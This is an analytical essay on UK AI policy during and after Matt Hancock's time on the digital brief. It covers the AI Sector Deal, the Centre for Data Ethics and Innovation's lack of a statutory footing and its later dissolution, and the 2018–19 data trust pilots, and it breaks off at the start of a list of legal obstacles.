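# UK AI policy under Matt Hancock: criticisms and assessments

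## What Hancock did, and Parliament's first verdict

Matt Hancock, a former Conservative politician, held the UK government's digital brief from July 2016 to July 2018. In that time, ministers assembled a national programme for artificial intelligence (AI). They funded research and training, announced several new public bodies and backed "data trusts", a way for organisations to share data under agreed rules. They proposed no general law on AI. Their "light-touch" approach was to promote the technology and add AI-specific law only if somebody showed a gap in existing law. Existing regulators remained responsible for oversight, each within its own field, an arrangement known as sector-led regulation.

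In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Lords AI Committee) published *AI in the UK*. The committee praised the government's speed and asked who in the cabinet was responsible for AI. Later critics focused on the ethics body, data trusts and the absence of legislation. How far this praise and criticism applies to Hancock depends on what he decided himself, and he shared or inherited many of the decisions.

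### Posts and programme

According to the UK Parliament's record of his career, *Matt Hancock*, Hancock was Minister for the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, from May 2015 to 14 July 2016. The next day he became minister of state for digital policy at the culture department, which later added "Digital" to its name (DCMS). He ran that department as secretary of state, with a seat in the cabinet, from 8 January to 9 July 2018, and then served as health secretary until June 2021. He was therefore a junior minister for three quarters of his time on the digital brief. His official biography, the UK Government's *The Rt Hon Matt Hancock*, lists broadband, broadcasting, the creative industries, cyber and the tech industry among his duties as digital minister, but does not include AI by name.

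Hancock had taken up data ethics earlier, while still at the Cabinet Office. On 19 May 2016 he launched a Data Science Ethical Framework, which gathered the relevant laws and good practice into guidance for officials working with data. In *Data Science Ethical Framework launch*, he called it a first version and asked for help improving it. He wanted people in government to feel confident using new techniques, and he thought the biggest risk was "to do nothing". This view treats ethical guidance as a way to help bring a technology into use, and he said much the same about AI for the next two years.

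The AI programme began in March 2017, when the government's Digital Strategy announced an independent review of the industry. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who then ran BenevolentAI's technology division, published the Hall-Pesenti Review that October, with 18 recommendations. According to the UK Government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), ministers had asked the pair how AI could "best thrive and grow" in the UK. Pesenti summarised their answer as better access to data, more people with AI skills and wider uptake. The review largely left the governance of AI to others, in keeping with its commission to plan for the industry's growth.

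The chancellor, Philip Hammond, presented the Budget on 22 November 2017. It provided over £75 million to carry out the review's main recommendations, including exploratory work on data trusts, according to the law firm Ashfords in *Autumn Budget 2017* (2017). The National Law Review reported a further £10 million to help regulators develop new ways of getting products to market. The Budget also announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which ministers described as the first national advisory body of its kind. Some researchers welcomed the centre. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, published a statement from Stephen Cave of its sister institute, who said that he and his colleagues had long supported such a body. A few days later the government's Industrial Strategy named AI and data as one of four "Grand Challenges" for the economy.

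The last of these measures was the AI Sector Deal, an agreement between government and industry, on 26 April 2018. Hancock spoke of a billion pounds at the launch. The UK Government's *AI Sector Deal* gives the figure as up to £950 million, of which £603 million was newly allocated and £342 million, over a third of the total, came from existing budgets. The accompanying announcement, the UK Government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018), promised 1,000 government-funded AI doctorates by 2025 and training for 8,000 computer science teachers. It put the cost of the CDEI at £9 million, about a hundredth of the deal's value.

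Four bodies were to carry out the programme. The Office for AI, a team of civil servants shared between DCMS and the business department (BEIS) and answerable to ministers, was to put the deal into effect. On the AI Council, leading people from industry and universities would oversee that work and advise the government. The CDEI would advise on the ethical use of data and AI, without regulatory powers. The Alan Turing Institute, set up in 2015 as a data science centre, also became the national centre for AI research.

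Hancock defended keeping the bodies separate when he gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 12 December 2017, recorded in its *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*. He said ministers had considered merging them but had found a reason against it in each case. The Turing Institute, he argued, should not also do the government's thinking on ethics, because it took sponsorship from industry and worked directly for companies developing AI. He admitted that the arrangement was "tricky" and risked "underlap" as well as overlap. Lord Henley, the BEIS minister beside him, was more relaxed about having several bodies and proposed to let a hundred flowers bloom.

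### Why growth and ethics went together

In *Matt Hancock speaking at the launch of the AI Sector Deal*, Hancock based his case for joining ethics and innovation on trust, which he said underpins a strong economy. He said the two should be "mutually reinforcing, not mutually exclusive". His model was the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which oversees fertility treatment and embryo research. Those techniques had promised a great deal and raised profound moral questions, and he said the authority led both the practical work and the ethical thinking. He wanted a similar body for AI, in which technical experts who knew what was possible would sit with ethicists who understood what ought to be done.

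He also thought that companies would welcome an official body. His example to the Lords AI Committee was the driverless car. A human driver settles certain moral questions implicitly, in the moment, while a programmer has to write the answers down beforehand. Manufacturers think society should decide those answers, but they cannot finish the software without them, so it would help them if an official body supplied them.

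This is persuasive for driverless cars, but less so for a product that makes money by doing what people object to, because the ethical choice then conflicts with the profitable one. Hancock turned to liberal philosophy for such conflicts. In *Matt Hancock's speech in Davos on Reimagining Policy-Making for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, he said in January 2018 that the government would cherish freedom online "but not the freedom to harm others". He also said that regulation must support innovation "right across the board", but did not explain which principle would take priority if the two conflicted. The CDEI was an awkward place to settle the matter because he wanted it to advocate AI's benefits in public, "within reasonable bounds", as well as think about its ethics.

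Hancock was more optimistic about growth than some of the peers. Lord Puttnam asked whether he was worried that large American companies were buying the most promising AI start-ups, and called the sale of the chip designer ARM to a foreign buyer tragic. Hancock replied that "one person's sale is another person's investment", and said ARM's founders had stayed in Britain and could now put their money into new firms. Puttnam asked why Britain did not use golden shares, special holdings that let a government block a takeover, when its competitors had policies for keeping the companies they built. Hancock answered that the country had gained enormously from being open to foreign buyers.

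Lord Giddens pressed Hancock on jobs. He pointed out that farming and manufacturing had already shed most of their workers, and that if machines now took over services, it was unclear where people would work next. Hancock thought the answer made no difference to policy, because the jobs that machines could do would disappear in any case and the government's task was to attract new ones and train people for them. He told the committee that he was descended from Richard Hancock, who had led a thousand Luddites in smashing looms around Nottinghamshire.

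### How much of it was his

Hancock did less than his speeches suggest. The CDEI was a pledge in the 2017 Conservative manifesto, as he told the peers himself. In evidence for the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Hall recalled only that her review was commissioned "under Theresa May", then prime minister. When the review came out, the government's announcement quoted Karen Bradley, then Hancock's superior, and Greg Clark, the business secretary, but not Hancock.

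BEIS and DCMS shared the AI brief throughout. By Hancock's account, BEIS led on the use of AI across the economy, while DCMS led on the AI sector and digital strategy. Clark and Hancock announced the Sector Deal together and signed its foreword with Hall and Pesenti, who was by then vice president of AI at Facebook.

Much of the delivery also fell to other people. The CDEI opened in November 2018, four months after Hancock had moved to health, and the data trust pilots reported in April 2019. The Sector Deal had scheduled the AI Council's first meeting for the second quarter of 2018, but the UK Government's *AI Sector Deal - one year on* (2019) still listed it among the plans for the coming summer. Hancock can fairly take credit or blame for the design of these institutions, which he defended in Parliament and put his name to as a cabinet minister, but his successors were mostly responsible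 for their later conduct.

### The committee's verdict and the government's reply

The Lords AI Committee, chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, called the new policies "nascent, but welcome" and a good base to build on. It welcomed the speed and enthusiasm with which ministers had responded to AI. But it agreed with a witness, Nicola Perrin, that there had been a "proliferation of different bodies" and that it needed to be much clearer who governed what. Perrin had said this on 21 November 2017, the day before the Budget that announced the CDEI.

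The peers wanted the Office for AI to write a national policy framework, aligned with the Industrial Strategy and overseen by the AI Council. They wanted the new bodies to agree their work programmes with one another every quarter. They asked the government to clarify who "around the Cabinet table" was responsible for AI policy, and where the public should take complaints about AI that did not involve personal data. They also asked for an annual progress report to Parliament. They believed that earlier government programmes for AI had lacked clear objectives and that potential benefits had been wasted.

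The committee also had doubts about the Turing Institute. Pesenti had told members that his review chose the institute largely for its name, since nobody was going to found a "Turing II", and that some in the industry doubted it could deliver. David Barber, a fellow of the institute, said it could not easily take on more AI work with its existing resources. The committee therefore warned against a mere rebranding and asked ministers to check the institute's funding and its reliance on seconded staff.

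The Lords had already asked Hancock in December whether there should be a single minister. He replied that digital technology was breaking down the walls between departments and that much of his job consisted of working across them. That explains why many departments must take part, but not why none of them should be accountable for the whole. His reply on overlap was stronger, and the committee never really rebutted his reason for keeping ethics away from an institute with corporate sponsors. The committee's fear that the new bodies would get in each other's way was also a prediction, since in April 2018 the CDEI had not opened and the AI Council had no members. For the next year, delay was a more visible fault than overlap.

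In June 2018 the business secretary presented the formal answer to Parliament, the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). Ministers grouped the requests for a roadmap, a framework, a responsible cabinet minister and clear remits, and replied to all of them in three paragraphs about the Turing Institute. They wrote that the institute agreed coordination was vital and would support the Office for AI in providing "strategic leadership", and that they were exploring ways to fund the institute's wider remit. They did not name a cabinet minister or promise a framework. On annual reports to Parliament, they pointed to the usual procedures of the Industrial Strategy, which they might revise once the new bodies were running.

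Ministers answered other points in the same document plainly. They agreed with the committee that a blanket AI law would be inappropriate, and said the Ministry of Defence had no plans to change its definition of an autonomous weapon, which the peers had found out of step with other countries. Their silence about a responsible minister is therefore hard to attribute to the document's general style. The government published a National AI Strategy in September 2021, more than three years after the committee had asked for a framework.

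### AI in health

Hancock became health secretary on 9 July 2018. *What we know about new health secretary Matt Hancock*, published in Pulse Today for family doctors (GPs), said he had little background in health and was a keen supporter of technology. He had told the Lords AI Committee that ministers who impose a product on the National Health Service (NHS) from above will struggle, but that a product with "objective clinical results" in one place will spread by itself. His enthusiasm for the London company Babylon was slightly at odds with that test. In April 2018 he listed it among the world's biggest names in AI, and the UK Government announcement that quoted him also showcased GP at Hand, Babylon's video consultation service, which was then providing about 2,000 consultations a week. Five months earlier Hugh Harvey, a doctor who had run Babylon's regulatory department, had told the same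 Lords inquiry that he considered its symptom-checking app safe and effective for people who could use a mobile phone and read English, but that it had "yet to be seen" whether the app improved patients' health or relieved the NHS. Hancock also inherited unfinished work on a framework for sharing patient data. The committee wanted it published by the end of 2018 because it feared that hospitals making separate deals with AI developers would undervalue their patients' data. The UK Government had replied in June only that work was under way.

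## The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation: advice without legal independence

Critics of the CDEI have complained that it lacked regulatory powers, meaning legal powers to demand information, issue orders or impose penalties. Critics have also complained that it lacked a statutory footing. No Act of Parliament set out its existence and duties, so ministers could change or close it on their own. The two complaints are easy to confuse, but they are separate because a body with a statutory footing can still be purely advisory.

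Hancock deliberately withheld regulatory powers from the Centre and said so at the time, so the complaint that it lacked them is a disagreement with his policy. The other complaint is that it lacked a statutory footing. Hancock had promised one, and his successors repeated the promise until they dropped it in September 2021.

### A regulator as the model

Hancock told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in December 2017 that the CDEI "will not be a regulatory body", but would provide leadership on how people use AI. Yet the model he gave for it, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, is a regulator. The Lords report recounts that a committee under Baroness Warnock first worked through the ethics of in vitro fertilisation. Parliament then created the authority by an Act of 1990 and updated its role in a second Act in 2008. In written evidence, Baroness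 Harding credited Warnock's committee with having "settled public opinion" and set the framework for balanced regulation.

Hancock liked the way the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority combined scientific and ethical expertise. But fertility clinics need a licence from the authority, which gives them a good reason to care what its ethicists think, and he proposed no such licence for AI companies.

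To the peers, by contrast, the comparison and the planned statutory footing suggested that the CDEI would "not be dissimilar to a regulator", and they warned ministers against creating one inadvertently. They added that the plans could serve as a blueprint if the country ever needed an AI regulator. The peers blurred the distinction between statutory footing and regulatory powers, since an Act can confine a body to giving advice, but Hancock's example had encouraged the confusion. The committee also thought the remit very large for a new organisation, which was to write an ethical framework, recommend policy changes, promote data standards and help develop data trusts. Hancock saw the danger too, and said he did not want to give it so much to do that "we are trying to boil the ocean".

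### From promise to refusal

In June 2018 Hancock wrote the foreword to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018). In it, ministers said they would seek a statutory footing for the Centre "as soon as possible", and called this critical to its long-term capacity, independence and authority. They ruled out a regulatory role because regulators already covered the sectors that used AI. They left open the possibility of adding one modest power later, a right to request information from businesses, regulators and government departments.

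The Labour MP Darren Jones had tried to use the Data Protection Bill, which Hancock's department had just taken through Parliament, to put the CDEI on a statutory footing. He "failed miserably", as he recalled at a hearing published as the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019). There was a fair case for waiting, because the CDEI had no chair or board yet and nobody knew from experience what duties an Act should give it.

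Jeremy Wright, who replaced Hancock, published the government's conclusions that November in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). The department had received over 100 responses. Respondents strongly supported putting the Centre on a statutory footing, though most of those who discussed timing wanted a trial period first. They generally did not want a new regulator and disagreed about what powers, if any, the Centre should have. The British Academy and the Royal Society, which had called for a new data governance body in 2017, supported a statutory body without regulatory power.

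Respondents were less united about the body's purpose. Some businesses complained that the plans focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation. Some charities and academics feared that a body with close links to industry could not challenge unethical practice effectively. The department answered both groups by repeating that ethics and innovation supported each other.

Wright's department, DCMS, said it remained committed to putting the CDEI on a statutory footing and called the first phase "pre-statutory". In the meantime, the CDEI was an advisory committee of DCMS, its staff were the department's civil servants, and its chair had to agree the annual work programme with the secretary of state. A 2018 trade report that said the CDEI already had a statutory footing was therefore wrong.

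The terms of reference also changed between Hancock's draft and Wright's final version. Under the draft, the CDEI was expected to report regularly to Parliament on the adequacy of regulation, and might also set high-level ethical principles. Wright's version left out both. Ministers instead promised to answer the CDEI's substantive recommendations within six months, a firmer commitment than the yearly response Hancock had offered. The secretary of state, whom the CDEI was advising, would now lay its annual report before Parliament.

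Roger Taylor, the first chair, told the Commons committee in February 2019 that there was little legislative time and that he hoped to address the statutory footing early in 2020. When the Conservative MP Vicky Ford asked what difference a statutory footing would make, he said he did not think it would make "the blindest bit of difference". He said the board would act independently anyway and its only power was to advise. He agreed with Ford that securing an adviser's independence in law was right in principle.

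Support for putting the CDEI on a statutory footing continued outside the government. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office, published *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* in February 2020. The committee found that the government was not being open about its use of AI. It saw no need for an AI regulator, but it wanted someone to look for gaps across the existing regulators, and it endorsed the plan to make the CDEI an independent statutory body for that purpose.

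By the autumn the government's interest in ethical AI seemed to be fading. Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, described "a change in tone" in evidence recorded in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020). She said she had heard far more a year earlier about the UK leading the world in safe and ethical AI. She contrasted this with Canada, which had required its public bodies to assess an algorithm's impact before buying or using it.

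The Lords follow-up came out in December 2020. According to the UK Parliament's *No room for Government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report* (2020), the peers wanted better coordination of AI policy and thought it was time to move from deciding on the ethics to building them into AI systems. The government replied in February 2021 but did not settle the CDEI's status until September.

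In a written statement on 10 September 2021, John Whittingdale, a minister at DCMS, called the CDEI's existing status as an expert committee "adequate" and said the government was not planning a statutory footing "at this time". The statement was repeated to the Lords the same day (UK Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). The CDEI would no longer report to Parliament separately from DCMS, and its primary role would be "operationalising government's data and AI policy".

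The change of role mattered at least as much as the legal status. An adviser on gaps in regulation may have to tell ministers that their policy is wrong, which is awkward for a team whose main job is to carry out that policy. Taylor had told MPs in 2019 that an independent adviser must be able to say "these are things that you have done that you should not have done". The Lords did not debate their follow-up until 25 May 2022, eight months after the decision, when Lord Clement-Jones moved the motion recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022).

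### The case for practical work

Whittingdale's stated reason was that an internal review had shown that organisations trying to use data responsibly needed more active support. The CDEI was already running pilots with partners in local government, transport, online safety, recruitment and social care, and he wanted it to work out what terms such as "transparency" and "accountability" meant in practice.

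Some of the government's critics had asked for much the same. Kind told the Lords that organisations had published about 100 ethical codes for AI since 2017 and that the hard part was now applying them. Simon McDougall, the deputy information commissioner, also wanted to move from theory to practice. But none of this was a reason to end separate reporting to Parliament, since a body can run pilots and still report its findings to MPs once a year.

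The CDEI's early work consisted mostly of reviews. One examined online targeting, the use of personal data to decide what each person sees on the internet. The CDEI's *Public engagement* dates that review to February 2020 and notes its recommendations for government, regulators and industry. Taylor told the Lords that his staff had brought together groups of people, explained how targeting worked and asked what they would accept. The CDEI also published an "AI barometer", which identified barriers to using AI and gaps in regulation that might allow misuse.

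The CDEI published its review of algorithmic bias in November 2020. While it was under way, Taylor explained that people define bias in many ways and that any algorithm will fail some of the measures. A responsible organisation therefore has to choose between measures and be open about its choice. Kind mentioned an example from that summer, the dispute over A-level results, in which people disagreed about what was fair after the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades. Taylor chaired both Ofqual and the CDEI.

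After 2021 the CDEI made more tools than reviews. It worked on AI assurance (checking that a system does what its makers claim) and helped run a prize with the United States for technologies that protect privacy. Its best-known product was the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. In the CDEI's *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), departing board members praised this work. One of them, Marion Oswald, called the CDEI an expert and constructive critical friend, "perhaps uniquely within a government structure". These are farewell tributes on the CDEI's own blog, and they are better evidence of what it made than of how widely its tools were used. Oswald herself wrote that the transparency standard deserved wider adoption.

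The government eventually made the standard compulsory for central departments, and Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reported in May that the rollout was continuing. This is the best support for Whittingdale's argument, because a practical tool has outlasted the body that made it. But the idea went back to the earlier, advisory phase, when the bias review recommended a legal duty on public bodies to be open about algorithms that significantly influence important decisions about people. Advice and practical work were more closely connected than the 2021 statement implied.

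### The end of the board and the name

In early 2023 the CDEI moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff had been civil servants from the start, so the move changed less than it might seem. The CDEI had some distance from ministers because of its advisory board, which closed on 9 September 2023. The government did not publicly announce the closure, but it added a line to the web page where the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021) had listed the board's members.

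The Record revealed the board's closure in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, said nobody had discussed it with him beforehand. Another member said that ministers' officials had told the board around August, at short notice, and that the government would in future consult individual experts from a pool. That member thought the board's diversity had helped make the CDEI independent. The Record reported that the members had come through the normal public appointments process, unlike the experts in the new pool.

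"Sacks" is too strong a word. The department replied that the appointments were for a fixed term, and the minister, Viscount Camrose, told the Lords that the terms had ended that September (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023). Ministers let the board lapse, which they were free to do because no law required them to have one.

A former senior official at the CDEI, whom The Record did not name, gave the fullest inside account of its decline. The official said that staff had at first assumed the CDEI would move out of government, either by gaining a statutory footing or by becoming an arm's-length body, but that by the time it was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". The official had an interest in blaming ministers, and anonymity makes the account harder to check. But documents from 2018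 support the claim about a statutory footing, and the turnover of ministers is on record.

The government was also directing money and attention elsewhere. Taylor had £2.5 million of the CDEI's original £9 million to spend in the 12 months from early 2019, and he had told MPs that covering the whole field would need more. In 2023 the government gave £100 million to a Frontier AI Taskforce for work on the most advanced models. The unnamed board member contrasted the taskforce's focus with the CDEI's work on "day-to-day existing uses" of data and AI.

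In February 2024 the CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a name that the government said reflected its mission more accurately. The unit had about 33 full-time staff that spring. In January 2025 the department split the unit's work three ways, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). The Government Digital Service, which builds and runs online public services, took algorithmic transparency and the responsible use of AI in the public sector. The AI Opportunities Unit took AI assurance, and the Digital Inclusion team took research on public attitudes. In October 2025 Ian Murray, a minister in the department, confirmed that the unit had been "disbanded as a distinct directorate", in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

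The closest equivalent to the old board in 2026 is a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025) describes it as an "informal stakeholder group" of eight to twelve unpaid outsiders, who give an hour or two a month and report to a minister. Its initial term is one year. It first met in March 2026, under Jeni Tennison of the campaign group Connected by Data. In the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), she wrote that it "is not a governance body" and cannot provide assurance that public bodies are acting responsibly. The panel works with the officials who run the transparency standard, though, and plans to publish an independent report when its term ends.

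In July 2026 the government broke up the science department and, according to its *Machinery of Government changes*, moved the Government Digital Service to an enlarged DCMS, where the CDEI had begun. AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector went to the Cabinet Office. In 2018, Jones had wanted the CDEI to be in the Cabinet Office because he thought an ethics adviser needed oversight across departments.

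### Would a statute have changed the outcome?

Taylor was partly right in 2019, because several of the CDEI's weaknesses had little to do with its legal status. When Jones asked him what he could do if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to let him examine its systems, Taylor said he could only report the refusal publicly. Jones also described an ethics review of one police force's predictive software by a group of academics. The suppliers had claimed commercial confidentiality, and the academics had received documents so heavily redacted that they could conclude very little.

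An Act that only made the CDEI a permanent adviser would not have helped in either case, because both required a power to demand information. Taylor thought this was the natural first power to seek, but he wanted to test the voluntary approach before asking for it. Meanwhile, he planned to work with regulators that already had such powers, including the Information Commissioner's Office.

An Act also could not have made ministers interested. The former official recalled that the Office for AI also struggled to get the government's attention, but that office had no statutory footing either, so its troubles do not show whether law or politics was to blame. Political backing can make up for the lack of a law, at least for a while. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the well-funded AI Security Institute has no legal power to make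 companies share their models. The institute has nevertheless tested many of them before release.

Taylor was wrong to rest the CDEI's independence on the character of its board. He told MPs that, before any statute was passed, it depended on "the behaviour of the individuals", but that only works while there is a board. Ministers rewrote the CDEI's role in 2021, let the board lapse in 2023 and divided up the staff in 2025, all without needing Parliament's consent. If an Act had established a board, a duty to advise and an annual report, ministers would have had to ask Parliament to change the law or openly neglect a legal duty.

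Ministers could still have appointed agreeable members and kept the budget small, since statutory bodies often depend on them for both. A statute would therefore probably have created a modest adviser that ministers could ignore but could not dissolve without a vote. That would have been useful to the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which wanted somebody to keep looking for gaps between regulators. But the CDEI still could not have compelled a department or company to answer its questions.

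## Data trusts: from recommendation to pilots, and after

The CDEI's wide remit included helping to develop data trusts, which ministers hoped would ease a shortage of data for AI. Developers need large datasets to train machine learning systems, and hospitals, councils and companies hold much of the useful data. They often gain little by sharing it, and they risk breaking data protection law, giving a trade secret to a rival or angering the people the data describes. Even a willing holder has to negotiate terms with each developer separately.

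Hall and Pesenti proposed standard terms for exchanging data. The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) describes data trusts as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements" that would make exchanges of data "secure and mutually beneficial". A data trust was similar to a standard lease, which a landlord and tenant can adapt instead of drafting a new one, and was, in the review's words, "not a legal entity". Pesenti also described a second phase, in which people would place their own data in a trust.

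The AI Sector Deal, which Hancock co-signed in April 2018, committed the government to exploring data trusts. A month later, the Commons Science and Technology Committee suggested also using them as a forum for bargaining with companies that sought access to public data, such as NHS records, so that the government would not "simply accept what the developers offer" (Tech Monitor, 2019). The committee called this urgent because public bodies were already striking deals without full national guidance. Hancock left the digital brief that July, and the pilots began five months later under Jeremy Wright.

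### What counts as a data trust

The government's partner was the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit that promotes wider access to data. In October 2018 the ODI defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". This changed Hall and Pesenti's idea considerably, because a structure needs somebody to run it. In 2020 Jack Hardinges, who led the ODI's work on data institutions, added that the steward should owe a fiduciary duty, the law's highest obligation of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes to a client.

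Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, the computer scientist who later became the CDEI board's last interim chair, proposed "bottom-up" data trusts, in which individuals would pool their legal rights over their personal data and appoint a trustee to exercise them. The *Data trusts workshop note* (2019), from a Cambridge meeting they helped organise, objects that other approaches often leave each person to assert their rights alone, through complex legal processes. Kieron O'Hara of the University of Southampton proposed a more modest role in *Data Trusts*. He thought a data trust should support trustworthy use of data within existing law, and could not make an illegal use legal.

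In practice, the definition determined who could refuse a request for data. Two companies that sign a standard agreement answer mostly to each other, but under the ODI's definition they give some control to an independent trustee, who has to be recruited and may refuse their requests. Hardinges expected data trusts often to add "a fairly significant degree of friction" to sharing, whereas Hall and Pesenti had wanted to make sharing easier. In the bottom-up version, the trustee acts for the people whom the data describes and may bargain with the companies that hold it. According to Hardinges, the write-up of the Cambridge meeting suggested that the term "data trust" should apply only to trusts that helped people assert their rights collectively. None of the government's three pilots would have qualified, because each started from data that organisations had collected.

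The pilots' lawyers advised that existing law does not let a trust hold data as property, which is a problem because trustees in an English trust hold property for the benefit of others. Ben McFarlane, a law professor, suggested in October 2019 that a trust could hold people's rights over data instead. Hardinges thought the ODI could carry on without settling the matter, because other legal forms can also impose independence and loyalty. The National Trust, for example, which looks after parks and other land, began in 1894 as a not-for-profit company. This argument works well for organisations with their own lawyers but less well for the bottom-up version, whose members would depend on the trustee's loyalty because few of them could afford to police it.

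### The wildlife and food waste pilots

The three pilots ran from December 2018 to 31 March 2019. The Office for AI paid for the wildlife and food waste pilots, and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, paid for the Greenwich pilot. According to Wells (2019), in *UK's first data trusts to tackle illegal wildlife trade and food waste*, the aim was to produce a blueprint by early spring, which is a smaller aim than the title suggests. Roger Taylor of the CDEI co-chaired an advisory group that ran alongside the pilots. The group had 15 members from Europe, the United States and China and met online four times, according to the Open Data Institute's *Data trust exploration group*.

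For the wildlife pilot, the ODI worked with WILDLABS, an online community for conservation technology. Border officers could use software that recognises endangered animals and products made from them. Other software could detect gunshots in recordings from protected areas. Developers need pictures and sounds to train both, but conservation groups, scientists and companies hold these in separate collections. De Silva and Maxwell (2020), in *WILDLABS TECH HUB*, describe a study of barriers to data sharing that involved eighteen stakeholders, including Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the Border Force's animal centre at Heathrow. The ODI found a conflict of interest between academics who collected data for research and developers who wanted it for their applications. It thought trustees with legal duties could win the confidence of both groups.

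When the findings came out, Sophie Maxwell of WILDLABS was still seeking money to establish a trust. Another part of the same programme, which helped inventors turn conservation tools into businesses, had achieved more. One of them had sold over 6,000 acoustic devices by 2020.

In the food waste pilot, the ODI worked with the non-profit WRAP on ways to measure businesses' waste along supply chains. Wells put the cost of lost and wasted food at $940 billion a year. The pilot aimed to examine how British firms track waste, learn what would persuade them to share their figures, and design legal models that other countries could copy. The ODI admitted, in a passage that Tech Monitor quoted, that too few data holders could spare the time to discuss a data trust, and such firms are unlikely to give one control of their figures.

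### The Greenwich pilot

The Royal Borough of Greenwich and the Greater London Authority (GLA) were already installing sensors under an EU programme called Sharing Cities. The pilot considered two sets of data:

- **Parking and charging.** This covered coach parking and the spaces reserved for electric vehicles and electric car clubs. Charging-point suppliers, car club operators and parking sensors would provide information on which spaces and chargers were free and how drivers used them. Some of it was commercially sensitive.
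- **Energy.** Sensors in a council-owned block of social housing would monitor and control a communal heating system. The data could reveal more than the efficiency of the heating, because low energy use may show that a tenant is out.

The ODI mapped both services with officials in January 2019, interviewed the people involved and held design workshops. It asked Involve, a charity that promotes public participation, to work out how a trust would make decisions. On 15 March Involve tested the idea with 15 Londoners, paying them £85 each. Burall, Lansdell and Prior acknowledge in *Greater London Authority/Royal Borough of Greenwich data trust pilot* that such a small group could not represent the city. The participants found the energy data more invasive because it came from inside people's homes. On parking, they worried about tracking through number plates and did not want insurance companies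 to have access. They also did not trust councils or government to run a data trust, which was awkward because the likely hosts were a council and the GLA.

In Involve's design, the founders would first agree the trust's purpose and criteria for access, drawing on the views of a "mini-public", a small group recruited to reflect the wider population. Trustees would then apply the criteria to each request with help from a standing panel of residents and interested organisations, and would take difficult cases back to that panel.

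Trustees who followed the workshop participants' wishes would refuse an insurer's request for the parking data. A request from an energy company that wanted to offer tenants a cheaper tariff would be harder to decide. The participants wanted tenants to give clear consent before other companies approached them, even with an offer that would benefit them.

Running a trust in this way would have been slow and fairly expensive. Burall and colleagues estimated that consultation alone would cost £120,000 to £220,000 at the start and £20,000 to £70,000 a year afterwards. They expected the initial stage to take 6 to 12 months, longer than the entire pilot. Ed Parkes, the ODI's lead consultant in Greenwich, also asked where a trust's income would come from and how its trustees would relate to elected councillors.

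A bigger obstacle was that nobody had settled what problem the trust would solve. Burall and colleagues found that work in Greenwich had concentrated on the sensors, and that neither set of plans was developed enough for them to design a specific model, so they designed a general one. The ODI similarly warned in its main report that building technology before governance could tie a project to one supplier.

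Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts*, which draws on all three pilots, suggests that a trust may be most valuable when there are many data providers, many possible uses and different views about those uses. The parking data came fairly close to this, since several companies each held part of it. The case for a trust was weaker for the heating data, which came from one building with one landlord. The council could have adopted strict rules and a residents' panel there without creating a new institution.

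### Did any of them become a data trust?

None of the three pilots is known to have become a working data trust. A year after they ended, Hardinges wrote that people often asked him for examples of existing data trusts. His examples included UK Biobank, which looks after genetic data and samples from about half a million people, and HiLo, which pools safety data from around 3,500 ships. He described the ODI's pilots only as "first attempts to experiment with data trusts".

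By 2021 London had instead agreed on a federated system, in which organisations share data for specific purposes but keep control of it, and the London Datastore serves as the central register. Under the ODI's model, they would have given up some of that control. The Greater London Authority's *Smarter London Together Roadmap 2018–21* (2021) mentions the pilot in one sentence, under data ethics. In April 2025 the GLA was still using the Datastore as the register, and its head of data called it "a really important tool" (Wauben (2025), in *Local data sharing*).

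The first public assessments were generous. In April 2019 the ODI reported "huge demand" for data trusts around the world, and Greg Clark, the business secretary, spoke of clear enthusiasm. The food waste pilot is a reason to treat this demand with caution, since people can be enthusiastic about an idea without having time or data to contribute. Jeni Tennison, then the ODI's chief executive, was more careful, and asked for money to develop pilots such as the wildlife one, and for research into how to audit and regulate data trusts and into alternatives such as data co-operatives.

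The ODI commissioned the consultancy London Economics to write *Independent assessment of the Open Data Institute's work on data trusts* (2019), which came out about two weeks after the pilots ended. London Economics made an economic case for government support based on productivity and the development of AI, and treated data trusts as a remedy for market failures that discourage sharing. It could explain why a data trust might be worth paying for, but there was no existing trust whose benefits it could measure.

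Pinsent Masons, the lead law firm on the wildlife and food pilots, wrote the legal guidance with BPE Solicitors and Queen Mary University of London. They identified four obstacles:

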